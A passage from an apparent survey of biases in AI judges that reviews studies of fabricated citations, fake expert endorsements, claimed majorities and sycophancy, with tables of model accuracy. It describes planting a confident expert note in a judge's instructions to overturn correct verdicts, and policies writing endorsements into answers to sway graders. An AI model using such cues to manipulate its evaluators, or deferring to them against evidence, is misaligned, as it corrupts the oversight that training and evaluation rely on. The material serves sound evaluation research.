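A third kind of experiment tests how models respond to a claim that comes with a citation, with no judge in the usual sense. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench for this purpose. Its claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half are true and half are false, and each half is split evenly between real and fabricated citations, giving four conditions with about 55,000 prompts each. Every claim also appears without a citation, as a baseline.

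Seven models responded to the claims, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and judged whether the response contained a hallucination (false content). The table gives the hallucination rates for true claims and the direction of the effect on false ones.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
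|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 44% | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 37% | Fewer hallucinations |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% | Fewer hallucinations |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% | More hallucinations |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36% | 41% | More hallucinations |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 24% | More hallucinations |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% | No clear effect |

Khurana and colleagues say that every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation. This is wrong for Gemma 3 4B, which hallucinated on 42% of false claims even without a citation.

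With a citation added, Llama, GPT and Claude made more mistakes on true claims and fewer on false ones. This looks like distrust, where a citation makes a model more likely to reject a claim. The newer judges in the rerun of CALM show the same pattern, with accuracy going up or down depending on where the citation is. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes on both true and false claims, which is harder to explain. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation works as an endorsement for these models, but an endorsement should have helped them accept true claims.

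The prestige of the cited source made no consistent difference. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*, which does not fit well with the idea that models defer to authority. For some models, it mattered more whether the source matched the subject of the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 36% with a citation from another field, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 was insensitive to such mismatches.

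Real citations also raised the hallucination rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 3 to 16 percentage points. But "real" here means only that the publication exists. In half of the prompts, the publication comes from a different field than the claim, and all real citations for general knowledge come from the other three fields. AuthorityBench therefore doesn't show how models treat a source that supports the claim.

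Responding to a claim also differs from judging an answer. In AuthorityBench, the model doesn't compare answers or rate anything. A hallucinated response also doesn't necessarily reject the claim, because it can accept a true claim and then add false details, for instance about the invented source. Most importantly, a false response to a true claim is a mistake whatever the citation looks like, while a judge may be right to give a lower grade to an answer that cites an invented source.

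### Bias or sound suspicion?

CALM assumes that adding an invented citation doesn't change an answer's quality, so the originally better answer is still the right choice. This is debatable, because an invented citation misleads anyone who relies on it, and CALM's instruction tells the judge to consider accuracy. When two answers are close in quality, as they often are in the preference data, the citation could make the better one worse than the other, as broken reasoning does in another of CALM's tests. Choosing the answer without the citation would then be correct, and the 31% would understate the judges' accuracy.

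A judge without internet access can't confirm that Barnett (2017) doesn't exist, but there are reasons to suspect it. The full reference contains a field labelled "topic:", which ordinary references lack, and Nelson Mandela is an unlikely source for a puzzle about birds.

Citations written by language models are also often wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 53.2% of 5,140 legal citations by 15 models were correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real legal norm that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% to a norm that didn't exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations. It also found that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and that these cases are harder to verify.

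However, if a judge penalizes answers for doubtful sources, a more doubtful source should change more of its verdicts. The typed decision models fit this pattern when the citation is on the better answer, with the median model keeping 76% of its verdicts for a book and 65% for a quotation. The language models of 2026 kept nearly the same share for both (60% and 59%), although an unknown book seems more believable than most of the celebrity quotations. Their results look more like a general bias against references, unless the odd format of the book citations revealed that they were fake.

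The judges may also mark answers down because the added references clutter them. The preference data range from code to role play, and even a genuine reference would be out of place after a line of dialogue. The same judges mark down padded answers, and a long quotation is partly padding. Lukassen and colleagues' neutral note doesn't show whether clutter matters, because the note is outside the answer.

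So the newer judges have good reason to mark down these particular citations, but nobody has shown that they would spare a genuine one.

### What a test with real citations would need

A better test would compare versions of the same answer with no reference, a real source that supports the claim, a real source that doesn't, and an invented source in the same format. Another version, with a neutral remark of equal length inside the answer, would show how much of the penalty is due to clutter. The test would have to apply each variation to both the better and the worse answer.

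If a judge's suspicion of references is sound, the judge should lower an answer's score for an invented source but not for a real one that supports the answer. A judge that lowers the score equally for both is penalising references whether or not they are real. This matters especially in training, where a policy could learn to leave out real sources too.

Even a uniform penalty might be reasonable for answers whose references are mostly bad, so testers also need to know how reliable the references are in the answers the judge will grade. In the study of Colombian law, 90.3% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23.1% of Nemotron 49B's, so no single penalty can be right for both models.

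The same study shows why the test should include real sources that don't support the claim. Such sources accounted for about 97% of the bad citations, and a judge that recognised only invented sources would have missed them all. Judges can do better when asked to check citations. In that study, a model judge with a rubric flagged wrong or invented citations, and its flags matched the verdicts of a three-person legal team in 91% of cases.

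Researchers also have to decide what counts as invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Automatic verification matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It couldn't distinguish a nonexistent source from one missing from its databases, or check whether a real source supports the claim. The study therefore passed the 31,980 citations that verification had labelled fabricated or unverifiable to a language model with web search.

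Giving the judge records doesn't solve the problem if the records have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a cited document is no longer in force. With a correct record of which documents had been replaced, the judges did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the record lacked some replacements, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with the texts alone, usually without mentioning any doubt. When a label warned that the record was unverified or had gaps, three of the four judges largely returned to their results from the texts alone, including the false alarms. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and take a missing entry for a genuine but obscure source as proof that the source is invented.

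## Claimed expertise and expert endorsement

An endorsement cue is a statement that a person or institution with claimed expertise backs an answer, for example "a professor thinks the answer is B". Its weight depends on the endorser's claimed standing because, unlike a citation, it usually gives the judge no document to open. A claimed majority relies on numbers instead of standing, although some cues combine the two, such as "experts generally agree on B".

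Expert opinions can reach a judge without anyone trying to manipulate it. For example, a human reviewer may comment on a piece of work, or a cheaper program may screen it and label it a failure, and the comment or label ends up in the judge's prompt. These cues come from outside, but a policy could also produce an endorsement itself by writing in its answer that specialists have approved it.

### Professors who back wrong answers

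*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with authority cues attached to wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B, a smaller model distilled from it, are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The three non-reasoning models are GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.

In the factual part of the test, the models answered 100 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. A typical cue stated that Professor Johnson, a renowned history expert at Harvard, had given one of the wrong options as the answer. The table shows accuracy without and with such a cue.

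| Subject | Mean of five models | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61% → 47% | 94% → 91% | 53% → 43% |
| Chemistry | 55% → 39% | 91% → 78% | 53% → 38% |
| History | 68% → 51% | 69% → 52% | 74% → 75% |
| Psychology | 77% → 66% | 82% → 70% | 80% → 78% |

Mean accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points. Some answers would have changed by chance, but not enough to explain the whole effect. In chemistry, the models kept 44% of their answers when Wang and colleagues added the authority cue and about 72% when they added an irrelevant remark instead.

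Wang and colleagues think that reasoning models defer when they lack confidence. This fits DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought on a question about the emancipation of the Russian serfs, in which the model found evidence against the option that serfs had abandoned farming, hesitated to contradict the professor, and then chose that option. Most of the results in the table also fit. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell little in mathematics, where it was nearly always right, and GPT-4o's fell little in its two best subjects. But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell 13 points in chemistry, where it had been right 91% of the time.

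### Does an authority cue prompt checking?

The same models also judged pairs of answers that humans had labeled by preference, and here the cue did not cause a similar drop in accuracy. On the Emerton-DPO set, mean accuracy rose from 66% to 74% when the worse answer carried the cue. On three other sets, it changed by no more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that mentioning an expert prompts the judge to check the answer more thoroughly.

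A simpler explanation is that judges penalise the cue. Both explanations predict higher accuracy, because only the worse answer ever carried the cue. Putting the cue on the better answer would distinguish them, since a penalty should then lower accuracy and checking should not.

Lukassen and colleagues later ran that comparison with invented citations, and GPT-4o chose the better answer less often when that answer had the citation. This is relevant because Wang and colleagues' printed example for the preference pairs is a book reference, not a person's endorsement. The checking explanation also predicts poorly where accuracy rises. Checking should help most when there is something definite to check, but accuracy fell in mathematics and chemistry and barely changed on pairs of Python programs. If book references make judges less likely to choose an answer, but endorsements from Harvard professors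 make them more likely to, both results make sense without any extra checking.

On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-R1 gained 13 points, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a chain of thought, gained only 3. This comparison favours checking, but GPT-4o gained 14 points without a chain of thought.

Part of the rise may be noise. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy without a cue separately for each bias they tested, and on Emerton-DPO the mean was 73%, 69% and 75% in the other three tests. GPT-4o's accuracy without a cue ranged from 66% to 80%, and it was 66% in the authority test. DeepSeek-R1's gain is harder to attribute to noise, since it scored 81% with the cue and never more than 73% without one. So the evidence leans towards a penalty, but any real rise may be small.

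### How much the endorser's rank matters

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied only the endorser's rank. They gave 11 open models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, with a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". Each subject had four ranks, which in algebra ran from high-school student to professor. Every rank endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once. The models answered the questions themselves instead of judging answers, and none had more than 32 billion parameters.

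The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% and Gemma 2 9B scored 62%.

| Endorser | DeepSeek-R1 8B: right / wrong answer endorsed | Gemma 2 9B: right / wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 / −1.9 | −8.3 / +2.4 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 / −3.3 | +1.0 / −0.6 |
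| Chief medical resident | +11.6 / −9.3 | +6.7 / −3.8 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 / −35.6 | +27.3 / −22.5 |

Higher rank generally meant more influence, and most of the increase came at the last step, from chief resident to physician. DeepSeek-R1 8B also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. On the law questions, however, a law clerk had slightly less influence on Gemma 3 12B than a third-year law student.

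The first row is the most surprising. Mammen and colleagues describe the effect of a first-year student's correct endorsement on DeepSeek-R1 8B as near zero, but the model lost 12.7 points in their results. Gemma 2 9B did worse when the student was right and slightly better when the student was wrong, as one would expect if the student's support counted against an answer. An endorsement can thus count for or against an answer, depending on who gives it.

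Comparisons between ranks are more trustworthy here than comparisons with the prompt without an endorsement. Qwen2.5-14B was 16 to 21 points more accurate in all four question sets when the lowest-ranked person endorsed a wrong answer than when the prompt had no endorsement. Its accuracy also rose when that person endorsed the right answer. The prompt without an endorsement probably handicapped this model, and adding any line helped.

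Mammen and colleagues' method can't support their further conclusion that reasoning doesn't protect models from the influence of expert endorsements. They took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the model write anything, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 23 to 26% without an endorsement, about as well as guessing.

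To find out how models represent expertise, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per subject in the style of each rank, without naming the rank. For each layer $l$ of a model, they then computed the average difference between the internal activations $\mathbf{a}_l$ for the highest and lowest styles:

$$\mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{a}_l^{\mathrm{high}(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{a}_l^{\mathrm{low}(i)}.$$

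Subtracting this vector in the middle layers, a technique called steering, brought accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Adding it made low-ranked endorsers more persuasive. The vector came from writing style alone but changed how the models responded to job titles, so the models seem to represent style and titles in partly the same way. The subtraction results cover only wrong endorsements, so steering may also remove useful trust in experts.

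### Judges that can check for themselves

*Grounded but Not Immune*, from November 2026, tested whether endorsements still sway a judge that can inspect the work. It used about 980 tasks that AI agents had attempted, such as fixing software bugs and reorganising files. Depending on the task, the judge could run code, query a database, open files or search the web. Programs supplied the correct verdicts.

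Each judge first evaluated every task three times, and the majority counted as its normal verdict. The researchers then made up a domain expert and told the judge, in its standing instructions, that this expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

In one task, an agent had to insert 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it again confirmed all 200 records and noted that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the work, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict. It wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

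The table gives the totals for the four judges. The last column shows what accuracy would be if an attacker added the note only where the normal verdict was correct.

| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 66.8% |
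| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 50.5% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and would be the least accurate under attack. Some of the changed verdicts must be due to chance, because the researchers didn't repeat the three evaluations without the note, but chance can't explain most of them. On one large set of bug fixes, Sonnet 4.6 changed only 3% of its correct verdicts even with the note, while Opus 4.7 changed 37%.

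The note was usually more effective when it criticized good work than when it praised bad work. On database tasks, for example, it overturned 61% of correct passes and 34% of correct fails. The exception was bug fixes, where it overturned 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails.

Three people examined 97 of the overturned verdicts to find out why the judge had gone wrong. In 73% of cases, it had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. In another 18%, it had searched less thoroughly than it did without a note. One agent, for instance, had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but built its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note stating that the work was complete, it never looked at the real records and gave 95. In the remaining 9%, the judge had invented evidence or a requirement.

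The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more investigative steps, while the two open models did so less often. But nobody assigned the number of steps, and a conflict between the note and the evidence may itself lead a judge to keep looking. The Claude result therefore doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more likely to give in to the note.

A further experiment with Sonnet 4.6 varied the wording of a note shown to the judge. The judge went through a list of seven or nine possible errors in failed work, and the note claimed that the work contained all of them. When the note named a domain expert as its source, the judge accepted 80% of the errors it had not marked before. The figure was 69% for a reviewer, 62% for a note with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier model judge. A weak source persuaded the judge less than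 no source, much as a first-year student's support counted against an answer in the medical questions. Confident wording also raised the acceptance rate. With an automated checker as the source, the rate was 62% when the note used "definitely" and 22% when it used "possibly".

Averaged over judges and task sets, a casual note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

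### When a judge should defer

A judge that ignored every endorsement would discard good evidence. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and a real expert 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the expert is right are $0.95 \times 0.25$ to $0.05 \times 0.75$, or about 6 to 1. The Harvard professor was fictitious, but following a real one would have been sensible, because GPT-4o answered only 53% of the chemistry questions correctly on its own.

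But a judge's reliability differs from case to case. A judge that has counted 200 records in a database is unlikely to be wrong about the total, so an unexplained opinion shouldn't outweigh the count. The reversal in the database task is therefore a clear mistake.

The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* seem to take their own reliability into account to some extent. All four followed the note more often when their normal verdict was wrong than when it was correct, although wrong verdicts may also be less stable anyway. In about a third of the corrections, the note led the judge to investigate better. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked access to the list. Without the note, the judge assumed that the claim was true. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film was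 missing.

Instructions to distrust experts can reduce both the harm and the benefit of their input. The most effective countermeasure in the study was a one-line instruction to Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to stated verdicts. It reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%.

Whether the instruction helps depends on how reliable the notes are. Sonnet 4.6 is right on about 75 tasks in 100. If the notes were right 95% of the time and the same rates applied, they would add about 6 correct verdicts per 100 tasks without the instruction and fewer than 3 with it. If the notes were right only half of the time, Sonnet 4.6 would lose 3 correct verdicts per 100 tasks without the instruction and almost none with it. The two options are equally accurate when the notes are right about 68%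 of the time. A team that gets its notes from competent reviewers may therefore be better off without the instruction, unless someone could plant a false note.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested a similar instruction: "Don't just trust something because an expert said it." It raised mean accuracy in chemistry from 39% to 53% when a professor endorsed a wrong option. They did not test it with a professor who endorsed the right option, so their result doesn't show whether the instruction lowers accuracy in that case.

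### Training with cues that are right half of the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried to train a model to resist cues without teaching it to reject every answer that has support. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with two-option questions and claims about what most people believe. The claim supported the right answer half the time, so neither following nor opposing it was a useful strategy. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.5 if the claim was wrong. It lost 0.5 for following a wrong claim and 0.3 for rejecting a right one.

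The balance between right and wrong claims in training matters, because a model trained only on wrong claims learned to oppose the majority. When a claim supported the right option, the model kept 71% of its answers, down from 90% before training.

To check whether balanced training had made the model too sceptical, the researchers gave it expert endorsements of right answers, a type of cue it had not seen in training. With these endorsements, its accuracy rose from 84.67% before training to 89.33% afterwards. Without them, accuracy barely changed (77.33% before and 76.67% after), so the benefit of a true endorsement grew from about 7 points to 13. The researchers conclude that the model learned to verify expert claims instead of rejecting them all. If the sample was 150 questions, which fits the percentages, the improvement with endorsements amounts to seven questions.

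The result is good evidence that the model doesn't reject all expert claims, but it doesn't show that the model verifies them. A model that simply trusted experts more would also do better when the experts are right. The researchers define independence as giving the same answers with and without the cue, so a larger benefit from the cue means less independence.

Their main test is more informative because it includes experts who are wrong. After training, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.9% when the expert was right and from 73.1% to 75.6% when the expert was wrong. The gap between the two, which reflects how strongly the cue pulls the model, widened from 9.4 to 12.3 points. For claimed majorities, the same gap shrank from 13.7 to 8.6 points. With 432 test questions, the increase for experts could easily be chance. On two other question sets, the accuracy lost to wrong experts shrank after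 training, from 33 to 26 points on MedQA and from 54 to 42 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Those two tests had no experts who were right, so they can't show whether the model had learned to tell right experts from wrong ones or followed experts less.

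## Claimed majorities and stated opinions

A bandwagon cue is a statement that most people believe or prefer something. The standard example in tests of judges is "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question." The sentence gives no reasons and doesn't identify the people or how many there were. A stated opinion is the view of one person, often the user or whoever wrote the judge's prompt. Both differ from showing a judge the actual verdicts of other model judges, which a later section covers.

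### The judges of 2023 and 2024

In CoBBLEr, by Koo and colleagues, the note claimed that 85% of people preferred one of the two answers. Ten of the 16 judges chose that answer more than 70% of the time, including ChatGPT (86%), Vicuna (81%) and MPT (95%). An ideal judge would choose it about 50% of the time, so Mistral's 54% does not indicate bias.

GPT-4 scored 0%, and scored 0% again when the note claimed that 0% of people preferred the named answer. A bias against popular answers can't explain both results, because a judge with that bias should favor an answer that nobody prefers.

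In CALM, Ye and colleagues measured how often six AI judges kept their verdicts when the prompt claimed that a majority preferred one answer. This robustness rate (RR) ranged from 61% for Claude 3.5 to 79% for GPT-4o, compared with 86 to 93% when the same prompt was repeated. Per 100 verdicts, the claimed majority added 13 changes for GPT-4o, about 30 for Claude 3.5 and 19 to 22 for the other four judges.

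Claude 3.5's last place is surprising, since it was generally the most robust judge in CALM. When Ye and colleagues gave it judging prompts and asked it to look for biases, it identified the claimed majority in 92% of cases, and GPT-4-Turbo did so in all of them. Evidently, a judge can spot a cue when asked to look for it and still follow it when judging.

### Preference pairs and factual questions

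Wang and colleagues found the largest effects in 2025, when they told five models that a majority favoured the wrong answer. The table shows the models' accuracy without and with this claim on four sets of preference pairs.

| Judge | Emerton-DPO | Orca-DPO | Py-DPO | Truthy-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% → 65% | 72% → 65% | 79% → 72% | 65% → 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% → 19% | 67% → 35% | 85% → 55% | 68% → 40% |
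| R1-70B | 73% → 29% | 70% → 35% | 65% → 53% | 62% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% → 25% | 78% → 42% | 75% → 45% | 62% → 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% → 37% | 71% → 54% | 74% → 58% | 63% → 50% |

On Emerton-DPO, Llama 3.3 ended up choosing the falsely popular answer in four of five pairs.

Reasoning models were mostly less vulnerable to the bandwagon effect in Wang and colleagues' results, although their paper says such models tend to be more vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four sets, and R1-70B lost less than Llama 3.3 on three. Reasoning isn't necessary for resistance, since GPT-4o lost the least on every set without using a chain of thought.

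The effect was largest on Emerton-DPO, where mean accuracy fell by 38 points, compared with 19 on Py-DPO, which consists of Python programs. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar difference for typed decision models. Across all their cues, decisions flipped most often on pairs from Emerton-DPO, which match a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-4-Turbo answer, and least often on pairs from Py-DPO. This fits the earlier finding that cues mostly flip close decisions.

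On ten-option factual questions, the same kind of claim lowered mean accuracy by 4 points in mathematics and 2 points each in history and psychology, but not at all in chemistry. One possible explanation is that the model can check factual answers, and another is that a majority's view is more relevant to questions of preference. If 90% of people really preferred an answer, that would nearly settle which answer people prefer, but it wouldn't settle which answer to a maths problem is correct.

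These small drops may be unreliable, though. Each reasoning model has identical results in history and psychology, including the share of unchanged answers, which suggests a copying error. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy before the claim is 82% in both subjects, although it scored only 69 to 74% in history in the other tests.

A claimed majority can also change models' answers without lowering their accuracy, since a model that was already wrong can switch to the majority's wrong option. In chemistry, the models kept 59% of their answers with a claimed majority, compared with about 72% with an irrelevant remark, yet mean accuracy stayed at 50%.

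### Telling a judge to ignore the crowd

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies on Truthy-DPO, where the claim had lowered mean accuracy from 64% to 47%. Accuracy rose to 66% with an instruction that included the line "Make up your own mind first before looking at what others think", to 57% with a general request to reflect on possible biases, and to 74% with five worked examples.

The worked examples may have taught the models to choose the answer the majority rejected, rather than to ignore the majority. A judge that merely ignored the claim should return to about 64%, but all five models scored higher with the examples than they had without any claim. The majority was wrong in the example that Wang and colleagues print and in every test case. Training only on false claims taught the small model described in the previous section to reject true majorities as well. Nobody has tested the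 worked examples with a majority that is right.

In chemistry, the claim had not lowered the models' average accuracy. The request to reflect still raised the mean from 50% to 58%, presumably by improving the models' chemistry rather than their resistance to the claim, while the instruction lowered it to 48%. With the worked examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43% to 30%, while Llama 3.3's rose to 81%, more than twice its accuracy without a claim (35%). Five examples can hardly have taught Llama 3.3 that much chemistry, so the 81% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

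### The judges of 2026

In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, Lukassen and colleagues always claimed that the majority supported the worse answer. The first column of figures shows the excess, and the second shows how much more often the worse answer won.

| Judge | Excess (in 100 verdicts) | Change in wins for the worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *Language models of 2024* | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | +17 |
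| GPT-4o | 3 | 0 |
| *Language models of 2026* | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | +8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | +9 |
| *Typed decision models* | | |
| Solar Decide | 3 | +6 |
| Tev1 4B | 4 | +4 |
| D1 | 7 | +5 |
| Clef Flash | 12 | +12 |
| Kev 4B | 19 | +18 |
| Jev 1.13 | 20 | +22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 | +26 |
| Clef | 27 | +27 |

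None of the five new language models meets the threshold for a bias. They are much harder to sway than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not harder than GPT-4o, so this bias had already shrunk by May 2024 in at least one model. GPT-4o also did fairly well in Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping 81 to 94% of its verdicts on the preference pairs. CALM's original RR of 0.79 for GPT-4o now looks like the outlier.

The second column is less sensitive to chance, because random changes in both directions partly cancel out. For Qwen3.8-27B, the worse answer gained 9 points but the excess is only 6, which suggests the excess understates the effect on this judge.

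The column also settles the earlier doubt about whether a judge could pass this test by distrusting popular answers. Such distrust would make the worse answer win less often, and no judge in the table shows that drop. The new language models clearly penalize invented citations, but most of them still slightly favor an answer that a majority is said to prefer.

Five of the eight typed decision models meet the threshold. Perplexity Decider and Clef are the most informative cases because both are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B, whose own excess is 6. Turning this judge into a typed decision model more than quadrupled its response to the claim. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the fine-tuning, the form of the request, how the model gives its verdict or the missing explanation. The missing explanation is a plausible cause, because a judge that writes one can dismiss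 the claim before giving a verdict, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the question about Paris.

The format of the request seems to matter a great deal for Clef. In the main format, where the claim is in the same block of text as the answers, it raised Clef's probability for the worse answer by 0.26 on average. The increase was only 0.07 when the claim had its own field, and 0.03 when Clef also answered a separate question for each criterion, such as accuracy or depth. Perplexity Decider hardly benefited, with increases of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.16 in the same three formats. The alternative formats aren't a general remedy, because seven typed decision models met the threshold for a bias with the separate field and six with the separate questions, compared with five in the main format.

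### How much the percentage matters

Lukassen and colleagues tested claimed majorities of 60, 70, 80 and 90%. A judge that treated the claim as evidence should respond more to larger majorities, since 60% is close to an even split.

| Claimed majority | Median RR, typed decision models | Median RR, 2026 language models | Median rise in probability, typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
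| 70% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Every typed decision model kept fewer verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's RR also fell, from 0.86 at 60% to 0.75 at 90%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (0.93 and 0.92).

But the size of the claimed majority explains only part of the effect. Most typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, so a majority of 60% produced well over half as many changes as a majority of 90%. The rise in probability grows by about 0.02 for every ten percentage points added to the majority. If that trend continued linearly down to 50%, where the claim would favour neither answer, a rise of about 0.04 would remain. Judges may respond partly to the words "people believe that Assistant B is better", whatever number comes before them.

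In 2023, Koo and colleagues told models that either 85% or 0% of people preferred a named answer. ChatGPT chose that answer 86% of the time when the figure was 85% and never when it was 0%, so it apparently took the number into account and sided with the supposed majority. Vicuna still chose the answer 79% of the time when the figure was 0%, nearly as often as when it was 85%. Koo and colleagues suspect that Vicuna responded to the claim's wording and ignored the percentage.

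Ye and colleagues, however, concluded in CALM that the percentage made no significant difference, most likely because their test was too small. With the 150 pairs they used, an RR of around 0.70 has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the median RR of the 2026 language models fell by only 4 points between 60% and 90%. Their judges also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes output more random, whereas the rerun used 0 wherever the provider allowed it.

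The results may also depend on which answer the claimed majority preferred, which Ye and colleagues don't specify. If it was sometimes the better answer, the claim often agreed with the verdict the judge had already reached, and a larger majority would not have changed that verdict. The two studies don't conflict on GPT-4o, because Ye and colleagues also found that it stayed steady as the percentage changed.

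### Approval and disapproval in scores

Xu and colleagues had judges score one answer at a time and appended a note to the answer, such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" or "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Because the note is part of the answer, a policy could also write one itself.

Claimed disapproval lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points out of 10, the largest effect of any cue in the study. The drop ranged from 1.03 points on medical research questions to 2.46 on common-sense questions.

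Claimed approval also lowered the scores on all nine benchmarks. The smallest drop was 0.18 points, on school mathematics, and the largest was 0.78, again on common-sense questions. The average drop was 0.46 points, about 30% of the drop caused by criticism.

Xu and colleagues interpret the general pattern as a kind of negativity bias, in which judges start near a default score and take off points for bad signs more readily than they add them for good ones. That would explain why praise doesn't raise scores, but not why it lowers them. Perhaps judges penalise any answer that ends with a remark about its reviewers, because the remark is out of place or looks like self-promotion.

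Suppose that mentioning reviewers lowers the score by a fixed amount, and that the content of the remark then moves it up or down by equal amounts. The two averages would imply that the mention lowers the score by about 1.0 point and the content moves it by 0.55 points in either direction. Praise would then raise the score, but not enough to offset the effect of mentioning reviewers. This is only one way to split the numbers, and a neutral note, for example that 40 reviewers had read the answer, would test it.

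Whatever the cause, training a policy with this model as the judge would not reward it for adding reviewers' praise to its answers. The result may not carry over to stronger judges, since Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and one of the more easily swayed in the study.

### Opinions from a single person

A single opinion can also move a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues cite *JevAdvBench* by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a test of Jev, the typed decision model from the company TypeSafe. Adding an observer's opinion to the input flipped 12.1% of Jev's decisions, while placing two unrelated sentences around the question flipped 4.6%. The content of the opinion therefore seems to account for more than half of its effect. In the rerun of CALM, a claimed majority flipped 22% of Jev's verdicts, but most of the decisions in *JevAdvBench* were of another kind, so the two figures can't be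 used to compare the influence of a majority with that of one observer.

Opinions matter most when they come from the user. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic judge would prefer whichever answer the user seems to prefer, so its verdict would be of little use as an impartial second opinion.

Tests of claimed majorities may unintentionally measure sycophancy as well. In the rerun of CALM, the language models received the instruction, both answers and the claim in one message from the user, with no source given for the claim. A judge could therefore read "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" as a fact about people in general or as a hint about the verdict the user wants. Lukassen and colleagues' neutral note rules out the possibility that any added sentence would have the same effect, but it doesn't separate these two readings.

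An experiment could separate them by keeping the claim the same and changing only who holds it. The judge would read, in turn, that the user prefers answer B, that an unnamed stranger does, and that 90% of people do. If sycophancy is the main cause, the user's opinion should influence the judge more than the stranger's. The tests of agent judges in the previous section come closest because they varied the source of the note, but no note presented the opinion as the user's.

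### Rebuttals

A user can also object after the model has answered. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes an experiment comparing this situation with ordinary judging. A model first answers a question. In one version, the user replies with a different answer and the model responds. In the other, the same model gets the question and both answers in a single prompt and picks the more accurate answer. The researchers predicted that models would be easier to persuade in the conversation than in the side-by-side comparison.

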